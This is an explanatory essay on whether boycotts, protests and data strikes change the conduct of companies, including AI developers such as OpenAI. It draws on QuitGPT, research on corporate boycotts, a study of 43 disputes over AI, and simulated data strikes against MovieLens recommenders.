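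Yet $200 million is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, so the company could have afforded to lose it. The government has other ways to pressure a developer, as its treatment of Anthropic showed. Altman argued publicly that governments are supposed to be more powerful than companies, and that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon the democratic process because they dislike the people in charge.

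Campaigners might gain more by persuading institutions than individuals. QuitGPT's organizers say a supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures against a contract worth more than $1 million a year. Cancelling it would cost OpenAI as much as losing over 4,000 individual subscribers. But a university is likely to consider price, privacy and disruption before OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

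### The campaign after March

QuitGPT continued with university groups, school clubs in Minnesota and a protest rave in Berkeley. Its organizers said they would stop only when OpenAI's executives committed to ending donations to Trump and to technology companies' political funds, and the company refused to allow mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. They also wanted proof. OpenAI could claim that its red lines already met the second condition, but outsiders could not verify that without seeing the contract.

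By June OpenAI had not conceded to the campaign on donations. It said that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI" and that the company had not given money to any such fund. Brockman defended the donations as consistent with OpenAI's mission. That month the campaign also criticized OpenAI's reported preparations to go public.

In September, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of large language models, issued a different kind of boycott call. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argued that leading developers were taking serious risks without public consent and had no adequate plan to control them. He quoted Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

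Marcus does not expect extinction, but fears that unreliable models, rather than overly intelligent ones, could cause catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens or attacks on infrastructure. Marcus wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, systems that people cannot trust to follow instructions, and would end the boycott once they had fixed the problem. Marcus's reply to the objection that China would carry on regardless was that the United States should make a deal with China.

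Boycotting all generative AI is much harder for people than joining QuitGPT was, because they have no equivalent product to switch to. Someone angry about the Pentagon contract could cancel ChatGPT and use Claude instead. The broader boycott also calls for something that one developer could not safely promise alone if it believed its competitors would continue, whereas OpenAI and its executives had the power to meet QuitGPT's conditions.

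The Pentagon amendment remains the only change in a developer's safety commitments that can reasonably be linked to the 2026 boycotts. There is no sign that either campaign changed how a model behaves. If a developer had tightened its safety practices after September, it would be very difficult to attribute the change to Marcus's boycott, because prominent researchers inside the companies were raising the alarm in the same week.

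### The case against boycotting

The simplest objection to a boycott is that it's a poor use of effort. MediaPost's columnist cancelled ChatGPT but doubted that losing a $20 subscription would make the company listen, and noted that consumer boycotts don't often work. Galloway's original campaign was even harder to join, because few people can avoid Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta at once.

QuitGPT's supporters also wanted different things. The ones Platformer met outside OpenAI's offices worried about surveillance, data centres' water use, billionaires, lost jobs and human extinction. Most used AI regularly, and several already preferred Claude and had no ChatGPT subscription to cancel. A company facing such varied complaints cannot easily tell which change would bring its customers back, and it may conclude that none would.

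OpenAI's decision can also be defended. If the Pentagon was going to buy AI anyway, a supplier that insisted on its own filters and staff might do more good than one that set no conditions. OpenAI said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer and to settle its dispute with Anthropic. A boycott that punishes any company for negotiating could leave the work to less careful suppliers. But this argument depends on the safeguards being real, and OpenAI has asked the public to take most of them on trust.

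Leaving can also weaken the protest, as Hirschman warned, because the customers who care most about military use are likely to go first. Cancelling a subscription is still easy, and people can prefer another company's product without believing that a boycott will succeed. But people who want a particular safeguard would probably do better to name it, as OpenAI's critics did with bought data, and to support the employees who are also asking for it.

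## What studies of many boycotts and AI protests find

The Reddit blackouts, the campaign for GPT-4o and QuitGPT were all famous, and famous campaigns may not be typical. Some become famous because they win or because the company was already in trouble. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing many campaigns, or by checking what customers bought as well as what they posted.

### How often boycotted companies give way

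Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, has studied a collection of US corporate boycotts. Assistants searched the 1990 to 2005 issues of five national newspapers for articles containing the word "boycott" and kept the cases aimed at publicly traded companies. King's 2011 paper, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, covers 133 boycotts with 189 targets, since some boycotts named several companies. The most common grievances were religious (23 percent), followed by racial discrimination (13 percent) and the environment (11 percent).

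Estimates of the share of prominent boycotts that win a concession range from about a fifth to two fifths, depending on the sample. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports that 53 of 144 firms, or 37 percent, gave way in an earlier version of the data. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) puts the figure for the 133 boycotts at about 25 percent. A later study by King, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Sarah Soule followed 300 large companies and found 210 boycotts, about 22 percent of which ended in a concession, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

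A boycott may win only a small concession. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35 percent more with minority-owned businesses.

Companies can also respond to a boycott without conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts and found that the targets began publicizing more of their good works, such as charity and environmental projects, especially when the boycott received a lot of news coverage. This lets a company improve its image without admitting that the protesters have a point. An AI developer that responded to a boycott over surveillance by donating to schools would be doing the same thing, and the donation would not change the values built into its AI.

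### Why news coverage matters more than lost sales

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. The effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. Sales seem to matter less, because most boycotts barely affect them. In IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that shoppers buy out of habit and that many boycotters were never customers. For example, animal rights activists who boycott KFC probably bought little chicken before the boycott.

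Investors may react to a boycott even when shoppers don't. King compared each company's share return with the return expected from the wider market's movement. The expected return on a given day is a + b × m, where m is the market's return that day, and a and b are estimated from the share's returns over 239 earlier trading days. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. For example, if a is zero, b is 1.2 and the market rises 1 percent, the expected return is 1.2 percent, so a share that rises only 0.5 percent has an abnormal return of −0.7 percent. King added up the abnormal returns over two days and left out cases where other big news, such as an earnings report, came at the same time.

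The Kellogg School reported that share prices fell by about half a percent on average when a boycott began, and by 0.7 percent for each later day of national coverage. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.7 percent drop is $70 million, which could easily exceed the sales lost to the boycott.

Protesters had more control over press coverage than over the initial fall in the company's share price. Established organizations, public demonstrations and celebrity supporters all brought more articles, but none of them made the initial fall larger. Its size depended mainly on the company, with larger falls for large companies and smaller ones for those with spare resources. Companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies had smaller initial falls, but then attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as companies not on the list.

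These results are hard to apply directly to AI developers. Each boycott received between zero and six further articles, so the study cannot show what happens when a campaign gets heavy attention across the internet for a week. Newspapers may also write more about boycotts that already look likely to succeed. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares during QuitGPT, so any damage to its reputation could affect it only through staff, private investors or business customers. In 2017, King wondered whether boycotts had become so common that companies could simply wait for media attention to fade.

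Some effects take years to appear. McDonnell, King and Soule found that companies under frequent pressure were the most likely to set up a committee on social responsibility or publish a regular report on it. Between 1993 and 2009, the share of companies with such a committee rose from about 13 to 28 percent, and the share publishing a report rose from almost zero to 26 percent. Companies usually kept both once they had started them. To produce the reports, companies have to hire people who understand the issue, sometimes former activists, who can then argue for further changes from inside. Nike spent years denying responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories, then began inspecting the factories after campus protests in the late 1990s. Protest probably explains only part of the increase, because the most frequent targets are large, visible companies that might have adopted such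 reforms anyway.

### What shoppers do

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin American food company, praised President Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more Goya products. News outlets ran over 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, but only 18 of them mentioned the buycott.

Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu examined the purchases of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products at least once in 2019 or 2020. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) reports that Goya's sales rose 22 percent in the two weeks after the remarks, and 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonytė and Zhu, 2022) found no strong fall in heavily Democratic counties to offset this, and Latino customers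 did not significantly reduce their purchases. The increase had disappeared after three weeks.

The boycott was at a disadvantage because only about 7 percent of American households regularly bought Goya products and so could stop, while anyone could buy them in support. Some products, such as Adobo seasoning, also had no close substitute. Free publicity may explain part of the increase in sales, but the much larger increase in Republican areas suggests that politics also contributed.

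*Rejoinder* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) examined a January 2022 boycott of Spotify over COVID-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast. Card payments from 1.56 million people showed no measurable effect on subscribers or revenue in the following eight weeks, even though there was no organized buycott, a campaign urging supporters to buy more. The payment data could not show whether people using the free service listened less. Online discussion of the boycott died away within two weeks. Spotify subscribers would have had to abandon their playlists, whereas most chatbot users have less to lose by switching.

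Other economists objected to the Goya study that sales may be the wrong test if a boycott is meant to embarrass directors into dismissing a chief executive. But the findings are still a reason not to judge a boycott by how widely its hashtags spread.

Customers sometimes act on their values for longer. BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026) summarizes a study by Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell of 116 public stances companies took on issues such as abortion and racial justice. They used data from a payment card network that handles about a fifth of US consumer spending, and compared each company with thousands of others. When a quarter of consumers had heard about a stance, donors who agreed with it spent about 19 percent more at the company that month, and donors who opposed it spent about 12 percent less. The effects shrank over time but were still detectable a year later. The company's total revenue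 rose by about 3 percent.

Donors probably have stronger views than most customers, so these estimates are high for an ordinary person. The study also explains how a company's total sales can hardly change even when many individuals change their habits, because supporters and opponents partly offset each other. *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, from the Tippie College of Business, reports the same pattern in a separate study of bad news about companies' social and environmental conduct. The effect of an AI developer taking a stand would depend heavily on who its customers already are.

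### The 2020 advertising boycott of Facebook

Facebook is free to users and paid for by advertisers, so in 2020 the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Color of Change and other civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on it during July. More than 1,000 companies joined the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit, including Unilever, Verizon, Patagonia and The North Face.

The campaign's ten demands included a senior executive with civil rights expertise, regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, and refunds for advertisements shown beside content that Facebook later removed. The campaign also asked Facebook to close groups devoted to white supremacy or Holocaust denial, to stop recommending such groups, and to end special treatment for politicians' posts. Several of these resemble demands about the values built into an AI model, since they concern what an automated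 system promotes and what outsiders can learn about it.

Pathmatics, an advertising research firm, estimated that Facebook's 100 largest advertisers spent 12 percent less that July than the top 100 had a year before. Nine of them had publicly announced a pause, and these nine cut their spending from about $26 million to about $500,000. Some companies were cutting costs anyway because of the pandemic. Facebook's revenue for July to September still rose 22 percent from a year earlier, to $21.5 billion, and the nine companies' cut equaled about 0.1 percent of that.

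Facebook could withstand the boycott because it had more than 9 million advertisers, and the top 100 supplied only about 16 percent of its revenue. Most of the others were small businesses, many of which could not easily give up Facebook for a month because they depended on it to find customers while their shops were closed.

Selling advertising space by auction also protected Facebook. In a simple auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, three advertisers might offer $10, $9.50 and $9. The highest bidder wins and pays $9.50. If that company joins a boycott, the second-highest bidder wins and pays $9, so Facebook loses 50 cents rather than the full $9.50. This loss tends to be smaller when there are more bidders.

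The campaign still seems to have had some influence. Facebook's shares fell about 8 percent on 26 June, when Unilever joined, and recovered within two weeks. Also on 26 June, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that Facebook would label posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy, and would ban more kinds of hateful advertising. The company later created the post of vice president for civil rights and agreed with advertisers on common definitions of harmful content. In October it banned Holocaust denial, which it had allowed until then.

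The boycott probably hastened these changes, but it was not the only pressure. Holocaust survivors ran their own campaign that summer, and the critical final report of a civil rights audit that Facebook had commissioned in 2018 came out during the boycott. Some of the gains did not last. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

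### Departures from Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, laid off much of its staff and relaxed its moderation. Many users said they were leaving. In a Pew Research Center survey the following March, 60 percent of American adults who had used Twitter in the past year said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. A quarter thought they probably wouldn't be using it a year later. Pew also measured posting directly and found the most active users wrote about 25 percent fewer posts per month after the sale.

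However, taking a break is different from leaving, and some of these people may have taken theirs before Musk arrived. Mastodon, the main alternative at first, grew from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million by early December, then fell to about 1.8 million in early January. As at Reddit, people who left Twitter had to give up an audience that had mostly stayed.

Advertisers hurt Twitter far more than they had hurt Facebook, because Twitter relied much more on large brands. In July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Yet he did not restore the old moderation rules, and that November he publicly told departing advertisers, in obscene terms, to stay away. Twitter no longer had public shareholders who could object. A loss that large would probably have forced most companies to compromise, but an owner can refuse if they are rich enough and care more about the policy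 than the money.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

Most of the boycotts King studied targeted ordinary consumer companies. The broadest comparison of protests about AI itself is *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, by Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and got 296 results. They added cases from news reports and from two academic collections covering AI harms and decisions to abandon algorithms. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidate cases.

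The researchers included only cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution, which excluded manifestos and general online complaints. They stopped at 43 cases, when new ones no longer revealed new kinds of actor, tactic or outcome. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed evidence, and resolved the disagreements together after finding more.

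The institutions usually resisted, and Pi and colleagues sorted their responses into six kinds:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Denying or playing down harm | A US eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
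| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Keeping information secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for disability care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice |

These responses often failed in the end. A tribunal made Air Canada pay, for instance, and a court rejected Clearview's argument. But the responses still forced complainants to spend time and money proving their case.

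Pi and colleagues identified five factors that influenced the outcomes. People did better when the harm was concrete and traceable to a particular institution. Broad coalitions and publicity also helped, but were often not enough. Outcomes also depended on how much the institution would lose by giving way and whether it had an alternative ready.

The fourth factor was enforcement. Authors could sue Anthropic under US copyright law in a court with power over the company, and they won a large settlement. European regulators fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, but the company has no offices or assets in the EU and has largely avoided paying. The fifth factor was how people framed their complaint. When Idaho refused to reveal the formula behind cuts to disabled residents' care, the residents argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts. That led to a settlement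 in 2017, but Idaho was so slow to carry it out that a court found the state in contempt in 2025.

One factor could not make up for the lack of another, as two campaigns by Google employees illustrate. In 2018 more than 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google promised not to design AI for weapons and let the contract expire the next year. Employees have also protested since 2021 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government, but have not ended it. Google could leave Maven by not renewing it, but leaving Nimbus would have meant breaking a contract that bars the companies from withdrawing service because of a boycott. The Maven victory was partly temporary, as Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

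### Quick wins and the pause letter

Four of the disputes ended in victory within months. In August 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40 percent of A-level grades, which British universities use to choose students. After protests, the government went back to teachers' assessments within days. That December, doctors in training at Stanford's hospital protested when an algorithm left frontline staff out of the first COVID-19 vaccinations. Stanford apologized and had people decide the order instead. The eating disorder charity suspended its chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 after it gave users weight-loss tips. The South Korean company Scatter Lab withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 after it produced hate speech and people learned that the company had used private data from a dating app without consent.

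In each case, anyone could see the harm and who was responsible, and the institution could stop using the system without losing much. The Lee Luda case is the most similar of the four to the disputes with OpenAI, because Scatter Lab developed the chatbot itself. The company released a new version the following year, along with a checklist on AI ethics. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 fits the same pattern, because users had lost something specific, OpenAI had clearly caused the loss, and the old model was still running.

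The letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, had none of these advantages. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter encouraged wide debate about regulation, but no pause followed. The harms it warned of were mostly in the future, and the request threatened the developers' main business. As with Marcus's boycott, no company could safely comply alone. In 2025 an activist went on hunger strike for 30 days to demand that Anthropic pause, but the company reportedly never began talks.

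Pi and colleagues suggest that when harm has not yet happened, campaigners may achieve more by first gathering evidence and winning procedural safeguards, such as access to records. This is sensible advice for many disputes, but it is less helpful to people who fear an irreversible catastrophe, because conclusive evidence might come too late to act on.

The five factors are also tentative, because the researchers derived them from the same 43 cases they explain and have not tested them on new ones. It is easy to conclude that an institution had a convenient alternative after it has used one. Many of the institutions were government agencies or businesses that used an algorithm, and they can go back to human judgment more easily than an AI developer can stop building models.

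### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

According to the study's case table, 30 of the 43 disputes had produced at least some real change, six had produced none or only symbolic change, and seven were still unresolved. The resulting success rate of about 70 percent can't be generalized to all protests about AI, because Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented, varied cases, and some came from research on algorithms that institutions had already abandoned. Protests that nobody noticed had little chance of being included.

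Suppose, for example, that 50 out of 1,000 protests succeed. Journalists cover 40 of the successes, because a company backing down is news, and 40 of the 950 failures. A study of only the covered protests would find a success rate of 50 percent, when the true rate was 5 percent.

Collections based on press reports can also understate how often protests succeed. They miss the easiest victories, because a company that fixes a problem after a few private complaints may never appear in a newspaper. King's estimates have both problems, since they include only boycotts that a national newspaper covered. To find a true success rate, researchers would need to list protests as they begin, before anyone knows which will become famous, and then follow all of them.

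## Simulated data strikes against recommender systems

Past protests offer little evidence about data strikes because few protesters set out to withhold data, and outsiders could not see whether the companies' models got worse. Researchers have therefore simulated data strikes by removing some people's contributions from a public dataset and training a model on the rest.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against recommender systems, which predict what films, products or videos a person will like. In their smaller dataset, a strike by 30 percent of users removed about half the benefit of personalizing recommendations but hardly changed the system's overall accuracy. Vincent and Hecht later simulated conscious data contribution, in which users give their data to a company's competitor. They found that users could help a small competitor this way much more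 than they could hurt a large company by deleting the same data.

### How the simulated strikes worked

The data came from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The smaller of the two datasets contains 1 million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, on a scale of one to five stars. The larger one contains 20 million ratings by about 138,000 users.

The researchers used a common algorithm called singular value decomposition, which uses ratings to learn a short list of numbers for each user and each film. For example, one number in a film's list might reflect how frightening the film is, and the matching number in a user's list might reflect how much that person enjoys being frightened. The better the two lists match, the higher the rating the model predicts. The model has no list for a user without ratings, so it cannot personalize its predictions for them.

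For each simulated strike, the researchers chose users at random, deleted all their ratings and retrained the model from scratch. They then compared its predictions with ratings kept out of the training data. They tried 16 strike sizes, from 0.01 to 99 percent of users, and repeated each with new random groups 250 times on the smaller dataset and 40 times on the larger one.

Strikers in the simulation delete their accounts but keep using the site as guests. The site shows them films in order of average rating, regardless of their tastes. Boycotters delete their accounts and stop using the site, so the simulated boycott includes a data strike.

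### Surfaced hits

Most accuracy measures cover only people who still receive recommendations, so if four fifths of a site's users left, its average error for the rest might stay much the same. Vincent and colleagues therefore devised surfaced hits, a measure that also accounts for the people who leave.

A hit is a film that a user rated four stars or more. For each user, n is the number of hits among the ratings the researchers held back. The model puts those held-back films in order, and h is the number of hits among its top n. The score for the whole site adds up both numbers over all users:

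surfaced hits = (sum of h) / (sum of n)

A boycotter's h is zero, but their n still counts. A striker's h comes from the unpersonalized list.

For example, suppose ten users each have ten hits among their held-back films. Personalized lists include eight of each user's hits, so the site scores 80 percent. Unpersonalized lists include seven. If three users go on strike and the other seven users' lists stay as accurate as before, the score is (3 × 7 + 7 × 8) / 100, or 77 percent. If the three boycott the site instead, the score is (3 × 0 + 7 × 8) / 100, or 56 percent.

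The measure treats every hit as equally valuable to the company. It also makes any boycott look powerful, because the score falls roughly in proportion to the number of people who leave, even if the model works as well as before.

### What a 30 percent strike did

With everyone's data, the model surfaced 77.4 percent of hits in the smaller dataset. A boycott by 30 percent of users cut this to 53.9 percent, while a data strike by the same share cut it only to 76.7 percent. If the boycotters had left without harming the model, the score would have been about 54.2 percent, so the loss of their data explains only about 0.3 points of the 23.5-point fall.

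The strike looks more effective relative to the benefit of personalization. Personalized lists surfaced only 1.4 points more hits than showing everyone the films with the highest average ratings did, and the strike removed half of that advantage.

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers (30% of users) | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Extra hits from personalization | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
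| Share of that benefit lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Share of that benefit lost, non-strikers only | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the smaller dataset, a strike by 37.5 percent of users reduced the model's performance to that of an algorithm from 1999. In the larger one, the strike lowered performance more, by about 1.2 points compared with 0.7, because personalization had improved performance more there.

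Most of the damage fell on the strikers. If 30 percent of users give up personalized recommendations, the site loses roughly 30 percent of the total benefit before anyone else is affected. That accounts for most of the 37.0 percent loss in the larger dataset. Other users there lost very little, because many of them shared the strikers' tastes and the model could learn nearly the same patterns from their data. In that dataset, 77 percent of users would have had to strike to harm non-strikers as much as the 30 percent strike did in the smaller one.

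A 30 percent strike lowered the system's accuracy from 77.4 to 76.7 percent, a fall of less than 1 percent. It halved only the additional accuracy that came from personalization, and only in the smaller dataset. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* misread this result, reporting that such a strike "could cut the system's accuracy by 50%".

### What personalization is worth to a company

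The 1.4-point benefit may understate how much personalization matters in practice. The model ranked films that each user had already chosen to rate, and MovieLens users tend to give high ratings. Even a random order would have surfaced about 62 percent of hits. A commercial service has the harder task of picking a few titles from thousands, most of which a given user would never watch.

Vincent and colleagues note that personalization was reportedly worth $1 billion in revenue to Netflix. More recently, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the viewing of two million Netflix users that engagement would fall 12 percent if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone. It would fall 4 percent if Netflix went back to matrix factorization, the family of algorithms that includes the one in the MovieLens study.

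Most of these researchers worked for Netflix, and they estimated their figures with a statistical model rather than by turning personalization off. But they also ran a randomized experiment that changed which titles viewers saw, and the model predicted fairly well how viewers would move from one title to another.

On these estimates, if 30 percent of Netflix's users received only popular titles and nobody else was affected, engagement would fall by about 3.6 percent. Netflix would notice that loss, but it would lose about eight times as much engagement if the same people stopped watching.

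It would also be hard to strike against Netflix without leaving. Netflix learns from what people play and how long they watch, as well as from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A subscriber who stops rating but watches as much as before withholds very little data. The MovieLens data contains only star ratings, so the simulation could not model this problem.

Deleting only some of one's history may not work either. Vincent and colleagues cite research in which people could filter out part of their past preferences and get recommendations that were as good or better, so a partial strike could improve the model.

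### Strikes by people with similar tastes

A random strike spreads its effects thinly over the whole site. The researchers also simulated strikes by half the members of particular groups in the smaller dataset, such as women or horror fans, and measured the effects on the other half.

| Group on strike | Fall in hits, rest of the group | Fall in hits, other non-strikers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
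| Under-18s | 0.27% | 0.03% | 9.0 |
| Horror fans | 0.24% | 0.03% | 7.2 |
| Women | 0.38% | 0.09% | 4.2 |
| Ages 25 to 34 | 0.38% | 0.30% | 1.3 |
| Men | 0.71% | 0.64% | 1.1 |

The ratios come from unrounded figures. Women supplied only about a quarter of the ratings, so a strike by half of them removed much of what the model could learn about women's tastes. Men supplied the rest, and their strike made recommendations worse for nearly everyone.

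These declines are all small, but so is the total benefit of personalization. If women benefited from personalization as much as other users did, the women who didn't strike lost about a fifth of that benefit.

The pattern was not reliable for every group. When half the artists went on strike, recommendations for the other artists improved slightly. Groups whose tastes differed more from the average tended to have higher ratios, but this may depend on a few extreme cases, such as the under-18s. The link was not statistically significant when the researchers compared only the groups' rankings.

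Some groups of strikers also affected the site as a whole more than others. Compared with a strike by random users who had supplied the same number of ratings, a strike by half of the most active tenth of users did 1.84 times as much harm to non-strikers, while a strike by half of the retired users did only 0.52 times as much.

These results suggest that a small group might do better by recruiting people with similar tastes than by recruiting at random. Suppose women went on strike to make a company end a discriminatory practice. Other women would get worse recommendations and might move to a competitor, which would add to the pressure. But the strike would also harm the women it was meant to help, so some might refuse to join, especially if the service was cheap and had no good alternative.

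### Giving data to a smaller competitor

Vincent and Hecht imagined a Large Co. with a full dataset and a Small Co. with hardly any data. Some of Large Co.'s users dislike its conduct and give copies of their data to Small Co. In some versions they also delete their data from Large Co., which combines conscious data contribution with a data strike.

The researchers tested this on four tasks:

- predicting star ratings, using 10 million MovieLens ratings
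- predicting which items Pinterest users would interact with
- sorting 50,000 images into ten classes
- detecting toxic remarks among 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages

To compare such different tasks, they calculated how far Small Co. had caught up:

data leverage power = (Small Co. − baseline) / (Large Co. − baseline)

The baseline is the performance of a model with very little data or no personalization. In the paper's example, the baseline is 50 percent accuracy, Large Co. scores 100 percent, and contributions raise Small Co. to 70 percent. Small Co. has gained 20 of the 50 points between the baseline and Large Co., so the result is 0.4. If the contributors also delete their data from Large Co. and its accuracy falls to 90 percent, the gap shrinks to 40 points and the result rises to 0.5.

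Small Co. caught up quickly on every task. The table shows the share of users or data needed to bring it half, 80 percent or 90 percent of the way to Large Co.'s best performance.

| Task | Half of the way | 80% of the way | 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest items | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

A contribution from 20 percent was therefore enough to bring Small Co. at least 80 percent of the way on all four tasks and to make its film predictions about as accurate as the best published results from 2008.

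### Why the same data helps more than it hurts

Small Co. gains so much because ratings have diminishing returns. A model uses the first ratings to learn which tastes tend to go together, and later ones mostly confirm what it learned.

The same data can be worth far more to a company with little data than to one with a lot. Suppose, using a made-up formula, that a model with data from x percent of users scores 100x / (x + 5). Large Co., with data from everyone, scores 95.2. If 20 percent of its users give their data to Small Co., which had none, Small Co.'s score rises from 0 to 80. If those users also delete their data from Large Co., its score falls by about one point, to 94.1.

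In the simulations, when 30 percent of users contributed their data to Small Co., also deleting it from Large Co. added at most 0.05 to data leverage power. Even at 50 percent, deletion added only 0.03 for the Pinterest task and 0.09 for toxic comments. A group that must choose one tactic would usually do better to contribute its data, provided there is a competitor worth helping.

The results look less impressive when judged by the models' actual performance, most clearly for the toxic comment model. The researchers scored it by how often it ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With 1 percent of the data, it already scored about 0.9, which they used as the baseline. With 20 percent, it scored 0.96. Small Co. had closed at least 80 percent of the gap, but the gap was small to begin with.

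For the images and comments, the researchers had no record of who had contributed each item, so they selected items at random. One person's contributions are likely to resemble one another, so data from 20 percent of users might be less varied than a random 20 percent of the data, and help Small Co. less.

A more serious problem with the two recommendation tasks is that the figures in the table describe only how well Small Co. served people who had already given it their data. Across all users, including those who had not, its performance rose only in proportion to the number of contributors. If 20 percent of users contributed their data and everyone then tried the new service, the other 80 percent would at first get unpersonalized recommendations.

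That makes it harder for Small Co. to win over customers who didn't take part in the protest. Some might still accept a worse service from a company they approved of, perhaps by scrolling a little further to find something they like. Image sorting and comment detection don't have this problem, because a new customer can use either model without supplying data first.

Neither tactic suits every protest. People who think nobody should build a certain kind of facial recognition gain nothing by helping a second company build it. A strike against a model that helps doctors diagnose patients could hurt the patients, so Vincent and Hecht recommend helping a competitor instead.

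### Would 30 percent of users take part?

Vincent and colleagues considered a 30 percent strike realistic because, in surveys they cite from Europe and the United States, between 28 and 35 percent of people had chosen or avoided products for political or ethical reasons. Vincent and Hecht add a US survey in which 30 percent of respondents had stopped using a technology, or changed how they used it, to protest against a company.

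Other estimates are higher. Vincent and Hecht cite a 2017 figure of more than 50 percent from *Boycotts, Buycotts and Political Consumerism in America*, which is based on two nationally representative surveys and one of registered voters. *Political Consumerism* (2024) puts the share of Americans who had boycotted or deliberately supported a product in the previous year at 30 to 50 percent.

These figures are weak evidence for a 30 percent strike against one company. They combine protests against many companies, and most also include purchases made to support a company. If 30 percent of people boycotted something in a year and their boycotts were spread evenly over 20 companies, each would lose only 1.5 percent of its customers. Someone who once chose a different brand of coffee would count as a political consumer but might not delete years of film ratings.

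Actual campaigns against technology companies have been far smaller than the simulated ones. Even QuitGPT's broadest count in March 2026 equaled about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. The same share of users in the smaller MovieLens dataset would be 18 people.

Strikers would also have to keep going until the company gave in, while receiving worse recommendations than everyone else. Ali Alkhatib, a data ethics researcher, told MIT Technology Review that it's hard to get people to follow through on ongoing action. Someone who uses a search engine for five seconds, for example, may not feel part of a community with its other users.

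Strikes have one practical advantage over boycotts, which is that people can join without giving up the service. Vincent and colleagues argue that this would let people who cannot afford a more expensive alternative take part. Strikes might therefore attract more participants than boycotts, though they would need far more to do the same damage.

### From a worse model to a concession

These simulations don't include any decisions by the company. Vincent and colleagues measured the direct effect of losing data, but not the indirect effect if poor recommendations then drove other customers away, so they describe their results as a lower bound on the harm a real strike would do. That would be right if the company only deleted the data and retrained its model, but a real company could respond in ways that reduced the harm.

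The company might not delete the data. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions, but the simulated strikes also depend on the company retraining its model without that data. Users who cannot delete old data can still withhold new data, which would do the most harm where old data is of little use, such as in recommending a new television series or predicting traffic.

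A company could also improve its algorithm. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the old recommender system, while the other received each improvement as Netflix introduced it. The improvements were mostly routine changes that drew more information from the data Netflix already had. They raised viewing time by 0.37 percent and the number of days people watched something by 0.21 percent.

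In the larger MovieLens dataset, non-strikers lost 4.2 percent of the benefit of personalization. If Netflix's non-strikers lost the same share of a benefit worth 12 percent of engagement, they would watch on about 0.5 percent fewer days. As a rough estimate, routine improvements at the pace of the 2025 experiment would make up that loss in about five months.

The calculation is only approximate because it combines results from different services and measures. Netflix would have made many of those improvements even without a strike, so it would still be about five months behind where it could have been. That might matter if a competitor was close behind, but otherwise Netflix could probably tolerate the delay.

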